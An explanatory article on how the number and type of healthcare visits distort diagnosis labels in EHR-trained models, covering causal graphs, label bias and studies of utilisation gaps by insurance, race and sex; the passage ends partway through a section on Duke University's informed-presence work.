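# Healthcare utilisation as a confounder in diagnosis models trained on electronic health records

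## How visits turn illness into a recorded diagnosis

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health provider's digital file of a patient's visits, diagnosis codes, tests, prescriptions and notes. Providers create these files for billing, scheduling and clinical record-keeping, but researchers now also use them to train diagnosis models, which estimate from a person's record the probability that they have a given disease or will soon develop it. Training requires past patients with known outcomes, and developers usually use a recorded diagnosis, meaning a diagnosis code or equivalent evidence such as a prescription, as a stand-in for the outcome.

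For an illness to become a recorded diagnosis, somebody has to see the patient, order a test, read the result and enter a code. Healthcare utilisation is the number and type of encounters a person has with health services. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, defines an encounter as any professional contact between a patient and a healthcare organisation, from a hospital stay to a laboratory test and sometimes a telephone call. Two equally ill people can have very different numbers of encounters. Epidemiologists use the term informed presence to mean that a person's health and access to care affect whether they appear in the record and how much it holds about them. Where utilisation also differs between demographic groups, a model trained on recorded diagnoses can predict who gets diagnosed instead of who is ill.

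### One patient's path into the record

If a 40-year-old woman has undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, many things have to go right before her illness appears in a model's training data.

According to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), diabetes often goes undiagnosed for many years because blood sugar rises gradually and the early stages may cause none of the classic signs, such as blurred vision or unintended weight loss. Partly for this reason, the Association recommends that testing begin by age 35 for everyone. A patient without symptoms depends on somebody offering a test.

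A recorded diagnosis requires an appointment. Williams cites some estimates that as many as half of Americans have no contact with healthcare in a given year. In *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes*, Mahoney, Bradley and colleagues (2020) found that insured people had lower odds of undiagnosed diabetes in a survey sample of 13,029 American adults under 65.

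A patient who sees a doctor may still not be tested for diabetes, since a doctor treating a sprained ankle may never think of glucose. *Diabetes Mellitus Diagnosis and Screening in Australian General Practice* (Zheng, De Oliveira Bernardo and colleagues, 2022) covered 1.5 million regular patients of 544 practices. Of those at high risk of diabetes, 55% had any blood glucose test on file over three years. Only 0.3% of all patients had abnormal results without a recorded diagnosis, so in that system diagnoses were missed mostly for lack of testing. In an American analysis, *Detecting type 2 diabetes and prediabetes among asymptomatic adults*, people with more visits in a year had a higher estimated probability of undiagnosed diabetes. Poor health sends people to doctors, and evidently many of those visits don't include a diabetes test.

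Suppose she does get a test of HbA1c, the share of her haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects her blood sugar over the past two to three months. The threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%. Unless her symptoms or blood sugar already make the diagnosis clear, the American Diabetes Association asks for two abnormal results, either from two different tests or from one test repeated. If her doctor ordered only the HbA1c test, she has to come back for a second test.

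Many people do not follow up on an abnormal test result, or do not know that they should. In *Assessing connection to outpatient care among patients screening positive*, Koziatek, Annem and colleagues (2026) studied a programme in four New York emergency departments that tested HbA1c in patients with no recorded diabetes diagnosis. Of 9,897 people screened, 615 had a result in the diabetes range. The team reached half of them by telephone at least six months later. Among those with a new diagnosis, 46% remembered the result and 79% said they had since seen a clinician about it.

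The same survey also found a different kind of break, in which people had been diagnosed but the diagnosis was missing from the records searched. Some 44% of the people reached already knew that they had diabetes, although the programme had selected them for having no such diagnosis on file and had also searched participating outside providers' records.

Spanish hospital coders assign diagnosis codes from the discharge summary and never meet the patient. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (2026), Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues checked a sample of admissions against the laboratory results in the patients' full records. The type 2 diabetes code had a sensitivity of 79.3% (the share of admissions with the disease that were coded for it) and a specificity of 98.5% (the share without the disease that were not). Scaled up to the network's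 4.7 million discharges over ten years, these results imply that about 226,000 admissions of people with the disease had no code for it.

Finally, a researcher has to turn the record into the label that the model learns to predict. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024) used a typical rule for adults aged 18 to 44. A patient had diabetes if the record held two diagnosis codes, or one code and two HbA1c results of at least 6.5%, or one prescription for a diabetes drug other than metformin or acarbose. Everyone else counted as not having it. Our patient's doctor might properly confirm the disease in one visit with an HbA1c and a fasting glucose, enter one code and prescribe metformin, but under this rule her label would still be "no diabetes".

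A survey that tests blood from a national sample, whether or not anyone suspects disease, gives a rough estimate of how many cases are lost before a clinician tells the patient. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports that 15.8% of American adults had diabetes in 2021–2023, 11.3% with a diagnosis and 4.5% without one. Slightly more than a quarter of cases therefore had no diagnosis to record, and more are lost in coding and labelling.

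### Why a missing code counts as health

Conderino and colleagues used records from 454,612 patients of a large New York medical centre. Only 45% of them had any glucose or HbA1c test on file, so at least 235,000 people were labelled "no diabetes" without a test result in that record to support it.

Researchers treat a missing code as a negative label mostly because clinicians seldom record that they looked for a disease and found none. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a patient without a code was ever checked for the disease. Williams calls this hidden missingness, and distinguishes a "strong no", which is based on good information, from a "weak no", which is based on very little. Using only strong noes would mean discarding much of the data and keeping a sample in which sick people are overrepresented, because they have the fullest records.

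For an uncommon disease, treating a missing diagnosis code as absence of disease is also usually correct. About 3% of Americans aged 18 to 44 have diabetes, so a "no" for a randomly chosen person in that group would be right about 97% of the time. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) report in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* that diagnosis codes generally have high specificity and low sensitivity, which makes a code good evidence of disease and its absence much weaker evidence of health.

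Errors of this kind do more harm when they differ systematically between kinds of patient, which is called label bias. If training labels missed a random third of all cases, a model would underestimate everyone's risk but still rank people in roughly the right order. Visits are a common source of label bias because some patients have far more of them than others. In a cohort of 79,354 people with diabetes that Williams describes, the median patient had 22 encounters before the study's starting date, and the range was 2 to 1,437.

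### The causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Five variables are enough here. A is the demographic group, Z the true disease, V the person's visits, X the features that the model takes in (other diagnosis codes, laboratory values, prescriptions and so on) and R the recorded diagnosis, which becomes the label. Six arrows connect them:

- A → V: groups differ in how often and where they see clinicians.
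- Z → V: illness makes people seek care.
- V → X: each visit adds entries to the record.
- V → R: each visit is a chance to find and code the disease.
- Z → X: the disease leaves traces, such as a raised glucose.
- Z → R: clinicians mostly code diseases that patients have.

To isolate the effect of visits, the graph omits two arrows. An arrow from A to Z would represent a difference in true prevalence between groups. For example, Gwira and colleagues found diabetes in 18.0% of American men and 13.7% of women. An arrow from A to R would represent undertesting, where clinicians test one group less often than another at the same risk of disease. Without these arrows, the groups are equally ill and clinicians treat them alike during appointments, so any remaining difference comes from visits.

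V is a confounder of X and R, meaning a common cause that makes them look related, or more strongly related than they are (X ← V → R). Patients with more visits collect more codes of every kind, so codes for unrelated conditions turn up together. Conderino and colleagues found that patients with asthma had 3.01 times the odds of diabetes in the hospital record, compared with 1.23 times in a national telephone survey. When they controlled for the total number of encounters, the hospital figure fell to 1.42. This is why the field calls utilisation a confounder. Williams says that when two characteristics both depend on how much information a record holds, their inflated association behaves, quantitatively, much like ordinary confounding, and the ordinary corrections work under the right conditions.

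Visits (V) are a mediator between group (A) and label (R), because group membership affects visits, which in turn affect the label (A → V → R). Visits do not cause anyone's race or sex, so they cannot confound this link in the textbook sense.

V is also a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, here A and Z. Comparing only people who share a collider's value can create a false link between its causes. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 10,000 invented patient charts in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. The risk ratio is 1.0 across all the charts but 0.11 among the 1,427 patients of the rheumatology clinic, as if gout protected people from rheumatoid arthritis. People come to that clinic because they have one disease or the other, so a patient there without gout very probably has rheumatoid arthritis.

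The reversal also happens in real data. Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, compared patients with and without a torn rotator cuff, a shoulder injury, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The odds ratio between type 1 diabetes and a tear was 1.78 with ordinary comparison patients, but 0.75 when the comparison patients had to have had shoulder imaging. People get shoulder scans because their shoulders hurt, so many of the scanned comparison patients had other shoulder disease, and 4% had diabetes, compared with 1% of the ordinary comparison patients. The ordinary comparison has problems too. Its cases averaged 28 to 42 days of care at the centre and its comparison patients about 11, and the study counted anyone without a diabetes code as free of diabetes, so informed presence may account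 for some of the 1.78.

Every study of health records is affected by the collider to some degree, as Weiskopf and colleagues point out, because people who never seek care have no chart. In a made-up example, 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease. In the well-served group, 90% of ill people and 80% of healthy people have at least one visit; in the poorly served group, 60% of ill people and 30% of healthy people do. Among those with a chart, true prevalence is then 11% in the well-served group and 18% in the poorly served one. The poorly served group looks sicker than it is because poor access has kept a larger share of its healthy people than of its ill people out of the records.

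### Two visits against six

Under-recording pushes the other way, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose that each visit detects a disease with probability 0.2, independently of the other visits. The chance that one visit misses it is 0.8, the chance that n visits all miss it is 0.8 multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance that the disease gets into the record is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

Suppose each person in one group makes two visits and each in another makes six over the same period, with a true prevalence of 10% in both. For simplicity, the number of visits depends only on the group, and nobody receives a false diagnosis code.

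| Visits | Chance an ill person has the diagnosis on record | Recorded prevalence | Share of people without a code who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 74% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| 12 | 93% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Here the outcome is the recorded diagnosis, so a perfectly calibrated model gives the two-visit group an average risk of 3.6% and the six-visit group 7.4%, even though disease is equally common in both. The model will pass an audit that treats recorded diagnoses as the truth. The last column quantifies the difference between Williams's weak and strong noes. A person without a code is more than twice as likely to be ill in the two-visit group as in the six-visit group.

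The gap between the two groups depends on the chance of detection per visit, and the 0.2 used here is only an illustration. If the chance is 0.02, the groups' chances of a recorded diagnosis are 4% and 11%, which nearly matches the threefold difference in visits. If it is 0.8, they are 96% and practically 100%. The concern is therefore greatest for diseases that clinicians find slowly. Real visits are also not independent. A doctor who did not think of diabetes in March is not much more likely to think of it in May, so extra visits to that doctor will add less than the formula suggests.

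The word "confounder" can mislead here because the standard remedy for a confounder is to adjust for it. The two groups in this example differ only in how often they visit, so comparing patients with the same number of visits removes the difference between the groups. Someone could then truthfully report no disparity after adjustment for utilisation, even though the record would still be missing 64 of every 100 ill people in one group and 26 in the other. Assessing fairness usually requires comparing patients who are equally ill, rather than those with equal numbers of visits.

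Adjusting for the number of visits can also introduce collider bias. Outside the simplified example, illness drives visits, so if two people have six visits each, the one who finds visits harder to arrange probably had more serious reasons for coming. Conderino and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own correction for encounters, which can remove much of the distortion from informed presence but leave a smaller distortion.

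### Why deleting race or sex does not help

Removing race or sex from the model's inputs, a common first response to a gap between groups, does not change the predictions in the two-and-six example. Given only the visit count, the model assigns a risk of 3.6% to people with two visits and 7.4% to people with six, the same risks it gave the groups before.

Deleting the visit count as well does not solve the problem, because other inputs in X also depend on V. The number of codes, the length of the medication list, the count of laboratory results and the time since the last entry all vary with visits. These inputs help to predict R, so training favours them. The link between testing and recorded diagnosis can be strong. UK Biobank, a British research cohort, measured blood from its participants at enrolment regardless of clinical need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues,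 2026) reports that, among participants with diabetes-range values, 99% of those with an HbA1c test in the previous year already had the condition on record, against 39% of those without one. Part of that difference arises because a diagnosis leads to more tests. Even so, a model that relies on testing learns about care as well as disease. If a developer also deletes the group variable from the whole dataset, nobody can check how well the model performs for each group.

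### The bias can run either way

Frequent visitors can also be mislabelled, because any visit can add a false code to the record. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein describe "rule-out" codes, which clinicians enter while investigating a disease that the patient turns out not to have. They also mention upcoding, the billing of extra diagnoses or tests for higher payment, though at least one study that looked for it in electronic records did not find it.

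If, in the earlier example, a healthy person also has a 0.5% chance of receiving a false code at each visit, recorded prevalence becomes 4.5% in the two-visit group and 10.0% in the six-visit group. The six-visit figure matches the true prevalence almost exactly, but only by coincidence, and about a quarter of that group's codes are wrong. A group with twenty visits would have a recorded prevalence of 18%, nearly double the true figure, and a model trained on those records would overstate the group's risk.

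Illness can also go unrecorded more often in advantaged groups than in disadvantaged ones. Jeong and colleagues followed UK Biobank participants who had low haemoglobin but no recorded anaemia at enrolment. Over the next five years, anaemia was recorded more often in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived, and more often in non-white participants than in white participants. The severity of the anaemia did not explain either difference.

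## Why groups differ in how often and where they see a clinician

One group can see clinicians more often than another for three reasons. Its members may need more care because they are sicker, older or more often pregnant. They may have better access, which depends on insurance, cost, distance, time off work and language. The health system may also treat them differently once they make contact. Patients who distrust clinicians may not come back, and a doctor who thinks a symptom is trivial will not refer the patient to a specialist.

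Of the reasons groups differ in how often they see a clinician, only medical need reflects disease. If 70-year-olds see doctors more than 30-year-olds because they are ill more often, a diagnosis model is right to learn that they have more disease. If uninsured people see doctors less because they can't pay, the model would be wrong to learn that they are healthier. Visit counts alone don't distinguish these two cases.

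In the causal graph, group affects visits through true disease (A → Z → V), which represents need, and directly (A → V), which represents access. The way the health system treats patients can also act through A → V, as when a doctor doesn't refer a patient and so reduces that patient's later visits. It can instead act through A → R, as when a patient is undertested. Undertesting happens during a visit, so visit counts don't reveal it.

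### Need: age, disability and pregnancy

Age affects whether people see a clinician. According to *QuickStats* (2017), 63.1% of American men aged 18–29 had seen or talked to a health professional about their own health in the past year, compared with 93.2% of men aged 65 and over. The figures come from the 2015 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), in which government interviewers question a national sample of households.

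Disability has a similar effect. Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and most younger people who have it qualify through a disability. In *Use of Care among Non-Institutionalized Individuals Age 19–64* (2026), MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on insurance for people with low incomes, gives 2023 figures from another household survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS). In this age range, 27.8% of people with Medicare had more than 15 office or outpatient visits that year, compared with 13.1% of all adults.

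Pregnant women have regular appointments even when they are healthy. Clinicians measure their blood pressure and usually test for diabetes, so they can find conditions that would go unnoticed in a man of the same age. In the 2015 figures, 82.4% of women aged 18–29 had been in contact with a health professional, 19 percentage points more than men of that age. Among people aged 65 and over, the gap was about one point. Pregnancy and contraception probably explain much of the gap among young adults, but the survey did not include a question about why people went.

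### Access: insurance and cost

Insurance is the easiest part of access to measure. The table shows MACPAC's figures for adults aged 19–64 in 2023. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, so its column also gives a rough idea of how care varies with income.

| Over the year | Private insurance | Medicaid | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No office visit | 26.0% | 34.4% | 62.2% |
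| Four or more office visits | 40.4% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| Needed to see a specialist | 42.5% | 33.6% | 13.7% |
| At least one emergency visit | 10.4% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| At least one overnight hospital stay | 4.5% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| Bought no prescription medicine | 37.8% | 40.8% | 67.7% |

Uninsured adults were more than twice as likely as privately insured adults to go a year without an office visit. HealthDay's *27.2 Million People of All Ages Uninsured in 2024* reports that 11.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured.

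Some of this gap may reflect lower need, since healthy people have less reason to buy insurance. People often learn from a doctor that they need a specialist, and most of the uninsured had not seen a doctor. The survey answer on specialist need, like a diagnosis code, therefore depends partly on having seen one. This limits what can be concluded from the 13.7% of uninsured adults who reported needing a specialist, although that low figure seems consistent with lower need. Among people who did report needing a specialist, the share who always found it easy to see one was similar in the three columns, between 33.5% and 39.1%, which suggests that much of the difference arises before anybody identifies the need.

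Medicaid holders had somewhat fewer office visits than privately insured people but twice the rate of emergency visits and hospital stays. This difference, too, reflects both need and access. Some people qualify for Medicaid because of a disability, which would raise their hospital use, while others may go to an emergency department because they can't get an appointment elsewhere. Separating the two requires comparing visit rates among people with equally severe disease, as researchers aimed to do in a study of heart failure in New York.

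Insurance does not remove every barrier. Two people with the same policy can have very different access if one of them loses a day's pay for each appointment or needs an interpreter. Cost also leads insured people to delay or skip care. In the NHIS for 2025, 5.4% of respondents had gone without needed mental health care because of cost and 7.5% had not taken medicine as prescribed in order to save money, according to CDC's *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (2026). (CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency.)

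The size of any gap in visits between groups also depends on the survey. In MEPS, 67.9% of adults aged 19–64 had at least one office visit in 2023. In CDC's published NHIS data, 85.2% of all adults had seen a doctor or other health professional in the year before their 2024 interview. The NHIS figure includes people over 65 and covers more kinds of contact, and MACPAC notes that the NHIS usually gives higher estimates of service use. Both figures imply that fewer people go without care than in some of the estimates Williams cites, which put the share at half of Americans. Comparing one group's figure from one survey with another group's figure from the other would show a gap that doesn't exist.

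### Treatment by the system

Researchers can isolate the health system's effect on delays in diagnosis by timing the wait before a patient's first consultation separately from the wait after it. *Factors Associated with Time to Sarcoma Diagnosis* does this with a global survey of patients who had sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue. Women and men both waited a median of 30 days before first consulting anyone. The median wait from that consultation to diagnosis was 60 days for women and 35 for men, so slower help-seeking by women can't explain the gap in this sample. The survey recruited through patient advocacy networks and most respondents were women, so the sample may not represent sarcoma patients generally. A literature review cited in the paper did not consistently find a difference between the sexes.

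Clinicians' expectations are one possible cause. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports later diagnosis in women in southern Italy, and suggests that clinicians may think some diseases are more likely in men. A doctor who believes this would test women later for those diseases, even if women came in as often as men.

Need, access and treatment can all affect how often and where the same group sees a clinician. *Unveiling health disparities* (Hiatt, Ofori-Atta and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 6,664 transgender and gender-diverse people in Utah with those of 64,124 other people of similar age. The records showed mood disorders in 70% of the transgender and gender-diverse group and 25% of the comparison group, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio fell to 1.79 after adjustment for demographic characteristics and each person's number of diagnosis codes, used as a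 proxy for utilisation.

Hiatt and colleagues offer three explanations for the differences that remain: discrimination and over-medicalisation, differences in access, and true differences in illness. They can't tell from their data which of these is responsible. Adjusting for the number of codes doesn't solve this, because people with more illnesses have more codes, so the adjustment removes some of any real difference in illness. The researchers also identified transgender people by a diagnosis code for gender incongruence, so the group includes only people who had seen a clinician who recorded it, and leaves out transgender people who avoid doctors.

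### Where people go, and what each kind of visit records

Groups also differ in the type of care they use. *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (Cairns, Ashman and Kang, 2024) estimates that in 2022 Black Americans made 91 emergency department visits per 100 people, compared with 45 for White Americans and 41 for Hispanic Americans. The estimates come from the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, which samples visits at American hospitals. The exact ratios are uncertain because the survey had a response rate of 35% and its statisticians filled in missing race data for about a sixth of visits.

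Hispanic people had an emergency rate slightly below the national average of 47 but the highest rate at community health centres, which are clinics for people who have trouble getting care elsewhere. CDC estimates 768 health-centre visits per 1,000 Hispanic people in 2023, against 363 per 1,000 for the whole population. If the health centres use a different record system from the hospital, a model trained on the hospital's own records may be missing most of that care.

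Insurance groups differ even more in emergency care. Cairns and colleagues report 99 visits per 100 people with Medicaid or similar state coverage and 21 per 100 with private insurance, almost a fivefold difference. In MACPAC's table, people with Medicaid were only twice as likely as privately insured people to have had any emergency visit. Repeat visits by a minority of patients probably explain part of the discrepancy between these ratios, although the surveys also cover different ages.

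These differences matter to a diagnosis model because each kind of visit leaves different information behind.

**Primary care** offers the best chance of finding diseases that develop slowly, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic lung disease, because a doctor can take repeated measurements over years, provided the patient attends regularly. *Denominators Matter* (Cocoros, Ochoa and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of three large practice groups in Massachusetts. Among adults with at least one in-person visit in two years, 10.4% had recorded asthma and 26.8% had recorded high blood pressure. Among adults with at least two visits in one year, the figures were 13.0% and 32.1%.

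That increase could arise because sicker people visit more often, as well as because more visits lead to more diagnoses. Smoking barely changed, at 15.5% and 15.6%, perhaps because clinicians can ask about it in a single visit. Requiring two visits a year also raised the proportion of women slightly, from 54–60% across the three practice groups to 57–61%. Researchers often impose such a requirement to get more complete records, but it also changes who is in the data.

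Specialists have tests that can confirm or exclude a disease, so their records are detailed for the conditions they treat. But most of their patients are referred to them. If doctors refer one group less readily, specialist records contain fewer of its cases and don't show that any are missing.

Emergency departments mostly record the problem that brought the patient in. Staff tested or screened for COVID-19 at 22.8% of emergency visits in 2022, according to Cairns and colleagues, but testing for diabetes in New York's emergency departments required a special programme. A person with four emergency visits and no office visits may therefore have a long record that contains little about blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Those four visits may offer less chance of detecting a slowly developing disease than one routine check-up.

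**Hospital stays** produce many codes, partly because the patients are very ill and partly because payment often depends on the diagnoses recorded. But only 5.2% of Americans aged 19–64 spent a night in hospital in 2023. Hospital records can also miss conditions that were not the reason for the admission, such as the uncoded diabetes in the Madrid hospitals.

Some entries in a health record are not visits in the ordinary sense. Cocoros and colleagues tried a rule that automatically counted any entry with a diagnosis code, immunisation, prescription, laboratory test or vital sign as an encounter. Of the entries this rule counted in addition to in-person visits, 30% were telephone consultations that led to a diagnosis code or a repeat prescription, 20% were patient history and 17% were laboratory orders. Two hospitals that define a visit differently can therefore report different gaps in visit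 frequency between the same groups.

### Sex: more visits and earlier diagnoses

In the United States, women see clinicians more than men, and the gap is mostly in routine care. HealthDay's *Most Adults Report Source of Usual Health Care in U.S. in 2024* reports that in the 2024 NHIS, 93.3% of women and 87.1% of men had a usual source of health care, and 82.2% of women and 72.6% of men named a doctor's office or health centre as that source. Women made 65% more health centre visits per person than men in 2023. Emergency departments had 51 visits per 100 women and girls and 44 per 100 men and boys, rates that Cairns and colleagues describe as similar. CDC's *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older* reports that men were slightly more likely to rely on a hospital emergency room as their usual source of care (2.0% against 1.5%).

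If more visits lead to earlier diagnoses, women should be diagnosed earlier than men because they see clinicians more often. In *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups*, Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026) at first found that women had an earlier recorded onset in almost every category of disease. They used records from eMERGE, an American research network that links health records to genetic data. Their finding contradicted a large Danish study, in which women were older than men at most diagnoses, so they looked for a source of bias.

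The researchers found that women averaged 99.7 visits and men 86. A few patients with hundreds of visits raised both averages, and the medians were 34 and 29. Women also entered the record earlier, at a median age of 43 for their first hospital visit compared with 48 for men. After the researchers adjusted for the number of visits and the age at first visit, and corrected for testing so many conditions, only 204 conditions still showed a significant difference. Of these, 140 had a later onset in women and 64 in men. The adjustment had reversed the overall direction, which now agreed with the Danish result.

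Xian and colleagues conclude that women's earlier diagnoses may reflect surveillance bias, where people under closer medical observation have more chances to be diagnosed. They also mention that women made up 54.1% of their cohort and 48.2% of the Danish one, but the share of women in a cohort does not by itself change the age at which women are diagnosed.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of visits could affect the time to diagnosis. If women visit 16% more often than men, which is the gap between the two averages, and every visit has the same chance of detecting a given disease, the average wait from onset to diagnosis would be about 14% shorter for women. The difference would be about eight months for a disease that takes an average of five years to find in men, but almost nothing for a broken wrist, which sends people to a doctor immediately.

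Age at entry can have a larger effect, because a diagnosis can't be recorded before the patient's first visit. If two people both develop high blood pressure at 40, but one first visits the hospital at 43 and the other at 48, their recorded onsets can differ by five years. The mean age at first visit differed by only one year between the sexes, so this would affect some patients much more than others. Because the researchers adjusted for both variables together, their result doesn't show which one mattered more.

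If the visit count includes visits after a diagnosis, the adjustment would also remove part of a true difference for a disease that begins earlier in women. An early diagnosis raises the count, because patients with a chronic disease come back for check-ups. A condition that was no longer significant after the adjustment may still differ between the sexes by a smaller amount. The number of visits also can't explain why women had later onset in the 140 conditions that remained. Biology could cause that, and so could doctors taking longer to recognise the disease in women.

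### Denmark: free care, but only hospital records

Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues (2019) analysed hospital contacts for 6.9 million people in Denmark from 1994 to 2015 in *Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women*. Women were older than men at first diagnosis in most cases. Across 770 types of disease that were diagnosed later in women, the average difference was about four years, according to Technology Networks' *Sex Differences in Age at Diagnosis Examined in 6.9 Million People*. Everyone in Denmark has free access to care, so differences in insurance can't explain these results.

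The registry included overnight stays, hospital outpatient appointments and emergency contacts, but not visits to general practitioners or private specialists. A woman whose general practitioner diagnosed high blood pressure at 50, and who first went to hospital at 60, would appear as diagnosed at 60. If Danish women have more of their illnesses treated in general practice than men do, they would seem to be diagnosed later even if their doctors found the diseases earlier. Westergaard and colleagues do not report visits by sex, so readers can't check this. They say that age at first hospital diagnosis is not age at onset, and that they did not try to distinguish biological causes from bias in the health system, including how often people contact it.

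Women also tend to live longer than men, which may contribute to their higher average age at first diagnosis. More of them are alive to receive a first diagnosis at 85, which raises the average even if the risk at every age is the same for both sexes. Oestrogen may also protect women from heart disease for some years.

For a few diseases, the order of events is more informative than the age at diagnosis. The Rheumatologist reported that osteoporosis was an exception to the general pattern, with women typically diagnosed before they broke a bone and men afterwards. That is consistent with a health system that looks for osteoporosis in women but waits for a fracture in men. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, showed the opposite pattern. Men tended to be diagnosed with it before they were diagnosed with paroxysmal tachycardia, a sudden fast heartbeat,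 and women afterwards. Westergaard and colleagues speculate that doctors underdiagnose ischaemic heart disease in women.

British data from general practice ease the concern about hospital-only records. *Age and Gender Variations in Cancer Diagnostic Intervals in 15 Cancers* examined 15,987 patients with symptoms of 11 cancers that affect both sexes, in a country with universal coverage. Women waited longer for a diagnosis in six of the cancers, and there was no clear difference in the other five. The average gap across all 11 was 8.9 days, which is small relative to the overall wait. Men with colorectal cancer, for example, waited 114 days on average.

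### Timing the delay from the record

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Time to Diagnosis*, Sun, Bear Don't Walk and colleagues (2020) used the records of about 195,000 patients at Columbia University's medical centre who received one of 29 diagnoses. For each earlier condition on a patient's record, such as abdominal pain before Crohn's disease, they measured the time from its first appearance to the diagnosis, looking back up to three years. Women waited longer than men for 61.5% of these earlier conditions, and the mean difference was 14.8 days.

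*Large-scale characterization of gender differences in diagnosis prevalence and time to diagnosis* (Sun, Hardin and colleagues, 2023), a much larger follow-up, also found that women were older than men at most first diagnoses and, for most of 112 diseases, waited longer between symptoms and diagnosis. This held for patients with private or government insurance, and when the researchers considered only symptoms common to both sexes. The companion website, Columbia DBMI's *Exploring differences in disease diagnosis across genders*, gives the number of patients as over 200 million. The researchers suggest that clinicians measure or weigh symptoms differently in women and men.

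Visit frequency also affects measured diagnostic delay. The delay is counted from when a clinician first records a symptom, which may be long after the patient first feels it. For example, a woman and a man might both develop abdominal pain in January and be diagnosed with Crohn's disease in December. If she first mentions the pain at an appointment in February and he first mentions it in August, her recorded delay is ten months and his is four, though they were ill for equally long. More visits can therefore lengthen the recorded delay by getting the symptom recorded earlier, or shorten it by bringing the diagnosis forward. Comparing women and men with the same type of insurance doesn't solve this problem, because they can still visit at different rates.

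In the smaller study, the researchers also trained a diagnosis model for each of the 29 diseases, using patients' coded conditions but not their gender. They tested each model with different amounts of each patient's history, to simulate a doctor seeing the patient earlier or later. Sensitivity was higher for men in 17 diseases and for women in the other 12.

The model detected Crohn's disease better in men throughout, although the gap narrowed as more history became available. Women with Crohn's had slightly more coded conditions than men, an average of 23.9 against 22.7. The researchers suggest that the additional codes, many of them unrelated to Crohn's, may have made the disease harder for the model to detect. If so, a group that sees clinicians more often can have fuller records and worse detection.

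### Splitting patients by number of contacts

If visits explained the gap between women and men, the gap should disappear among people with similar numbers of visits. Calle Rubio, Esmaili and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Sex-Based Disparities in Clinical Burden and Diagnostic Delay in COPD*. They studied 76 women and 90 men newly diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease often caused by smoking, in Spanish primary care, where treatment is publicly funded. General practitioners confirmed every case with spirometry, which measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast.

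The median diagnosis delay, counted from the first recorded contact about breathing problems in the year before diagnosis, was 133 days for the women and 66.5 days for the men. The women were younger and had smoked less, but their lung function was worse. The volume of air they could force out in one second was 50.4% of the value expected for a comparable healthy person, compared with 61.4% for the men. Women and men did not differ significantly in the number of healthcare contacts before diagnosis.

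The researchers then split the patients into those with few contacts and those with many. Women had worse lung function than men in both groups, so more contacts did not mean that doctors found women's disease at as early a stage as men's. The difference in delay between women and men was not statistically significant in either group, but this is weak evidence that contact frequency explained the delay. Splitting 166 people into four groups leaves few in each, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

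A regression using all the patients supports the other reading. After adjustment for symptoms, lung function and other factors, women's delay was still about 2.4 times as long as men's, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of sex varied with healthcare use. They conclude that access alone does not explain the gap and that doctors interpret women's symptoms differently. Asthma may contribute, since women with an earlier asthma diagnosis waited longer, perhaps because their doctors attributed new symptoms to it. The gap remained after adjustment for asthma, but the study's entry rules should have excluded people with that diagnosis.

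The researchers again measured the wait from the first recorded contact and looked back only 12 months, so a patient who complained of breathlessness three years earlier would count as having waited at most a year. Women who consult earlier about the same symptoms would again seem to wait longer. The lung function results don't depend on how the wait was measured, so they are more convincing evidence that these women were diagnosed at a later stage of disease.

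The study included only people who eventually had spirometry, a breathing test, and received a diagnosis. Anyone whose doctor never ordered the test is missing from both contact groups, however many appointments they had.

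## Duke University: what changes when encounters are counted

With many thousands of records, instead of the 166 in the Spanish COPD study, researchers can add each person's number of encounters to a regression and see how much the association between two diagnoses shrinks. Benjamin Goldstein, a biostatistician at Duke University in North Carolina, and three colleagues published a test of this approach in 2016, using simulations and Duke's own records from 2007 to 2013. In the paper, they also coined the term "informed presence".

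### How far the associations shrank

Goldstein (2019), in *Design Considerations for Running Health System Based Trials*, presented the odds ratio between recorded diagnoses of depression and weight loss, shown in the table. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 3.98 | 3.81–4.17 |
| Also other illnesses | 2.82 | 2.69–2.96 |
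| Also number of encounters | 2.37 | 2.26–2.50 |
| Also both | 2.30 | 2.18–2.42 |

Adding the number of encounters to the regression removed about half of the excess over 1. Adjusting for other illnesses removed less, and made little further difference once encounters were included. The confidence intervals are narrow because Duke has many patients, but the first and third are far from overlapping, so a very precise estimate from health records can still be far from correct.

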